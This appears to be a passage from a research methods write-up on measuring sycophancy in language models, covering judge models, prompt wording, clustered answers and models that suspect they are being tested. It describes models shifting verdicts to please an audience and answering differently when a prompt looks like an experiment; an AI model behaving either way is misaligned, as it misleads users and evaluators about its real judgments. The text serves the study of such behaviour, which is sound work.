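
The Pander Score measures how inconsistent a model's answers are across audiences, on a graded scale. It works on ordinary prose, and its scoring method has been tested. It does not measure carryover, because each test ends after one reply. Researchers could extend it by having a neutral reader ask about the same claim later in the conversation. The slope of that second answer on the first user's apparent belief would measure carryover, and the controls for authorship would work as before.

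### Reasonable updating

Owen knows Nadia, so his opinion is some evidence of what she is like, and the 0.3-point effect of his attitude in the invented example may be reasonable. Researchers could tell some models that Owen has never met Nadia and only heard a rumour about her. They could also attribute the attitude to an uninvolved person, as Atwell and colleagues did, to see whether it matters that Owen is the audience.

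The part that comes from the message is harder to defend. The model wrote it using only the description and Owen's attitude, both of which it can still see, so the message contains no new facts about Nadia. Writing the message might help the model think, but better thinking should not lead it to opposite conclusions about her when the audience has the opposite attitude.

Botas and colleagues tried to exclude reasonable updating by dropping any prompt that either judge thought contained substantial new evidence. This filter removed few prompts, since the researchers had asked for prompts without such evidence. People also rated 77 prompts, but their ratings could not confirm that the filter worked, because it flagged one of these prompts and people flagged five others. Having people check the materials would still be worthwhile.

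### Scoring by another model

An experiment of this size produces thousands of messages, so other models will probably have to score them. In the Pander Score study, the two judges' estimates of the belief in a reply correlated at .91, and their combined estimates correlated at .77 with the typical human rating. Changing the judge did not reverse any clear difference between models. But one judge's scores for instructions were 6 to 34 points higher than the other's for every model. Researchers can therefore trust the ranking of two models more than the exact size of $T$.

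The judges should not know which condition a message came from or who wrote it, because labels made a difference in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Researchers should also remove phrases such as "as you know, she's wonderful", which reveal Owen's attitude. The judges should assess each message in a new conversation, because earlier verdicts can affect later ones. Echterhoff and colleagues took a similar precaution with their human coders, placing at least five other texts between a student's message and that student's recalled essay.

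Some models make poor judges because they use very little of the rating scale. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, two of the ten models chose one of two neighbouring numbers for at least 81% of their ratings, so their scores barely separated good work from bad. A short trial would identify such judges, and people should also score a sample of the messages.

Missing answers can also distort the results. About 7% of the replies in Temkit's experiment contained no clear verdict. Under the least favourable assumption about them, the average effect would shrink from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025. If a model refuses to criticise Nadia but praises her readily, dropping the refusals would hide part of how it responds to the two audiences. Researchers should report how many answers are missing for each audience.

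### The wording of the prompt

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track other people's beliefs, in which its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. On *SWAY* (2026), another measure of sycophancy, Claude Opus scored 0.505 for personal disputes when the prompt was a command and 0.003 when it was a question, though both prompts expressed strong commitment to the view.

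A single pair of prompts can't show that a reward or a rejection reduces carryover, because an incidental phrase might have caused the difference. Researchers should write perhaps ten versions of each instruction, keep length and tone similar across conditions, and check that the result holds for most versions. They should also question the model in a separate branch to check that it understood that Owen had rejected the message. If it didn't, unchanged carryover wouldn't be evidence for or against any of the explanations.

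Du and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow claims in the prompt less than smaller ones did. Carryover in a small open model may therefore be a poor guide to carryover in a larger commercial one.

### Repeated answers

Researchers can easily ask a model the same question a thousand times, but this is not like asking a thousand people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the answers all come from the same weights and training. More repetitions give a better estimate of how this model responds to this description, but they don't show how it responds to other descriptions or how other models respond.

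*GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much such clustering reduces the information in a sample:

$$D = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers per description, and $\rho$ is how strongly answers about the same description resemble each other. Dividing the total number of answers by $D$ gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With 20 descriptions, 100 answers to each and a $\rho$ of 0.1, $D$ is 10.9, so 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 183 independent ones. Temkit used the same reasoning to estimate that 8,387 scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

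The simplest solution is to calculate $C$ or $A$ for each description and treat each result as one observation. Suppose the own-authorship effect averages 0.4 points and varies between descriptions with a standard deviation of 1 point. A study would then need about 50 descriptions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking about five descriptions a thousand times each would not be a substitute.

Researchers who reuse the same audiences across descriptions also have to correct for the reuse in their analysis. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) made this correction in a study that combined up to 2,700 user biographies with 116 survey questions. The large effects of ideology remained after the correction, but several small effects of race and age did not. Claims about language models in general also require testing many models. According to *GYROval*, a statistical test meant to have a 5% false positive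 rate has a rate of 8–12% with only 11 to 20 models.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may answer differently when a prompt looks like part of an experiment than when it looks like a user's request for help. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind their survey questions, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Many cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

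The original procedure would probably raise the same suspicion, since few people ask a chatbot to help a stranger pick someone out of a group. For a more natural version, researchers might ask the model to summarise notes about a job applicant for a manager who likes or dislikes her, then to rate her for the personnel file. They can also ask about individual passages in separate branches, so that the conversation looks less like a questionnaire.

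A model may still realize that it is in an experiment. After each conversation, the researcher can ask the model in a separate branch what it thinks the conversation was for. Dropping the conversations in which the model was suspicious could bias the comparison, because rejection or an offer of a reward may make a model suspicious. Running the whole experiment in both an obvious and a natural form is safer. If carryover falls after a rejection only in the obvious form, the model may be reproducing what it has read about the human experiments.
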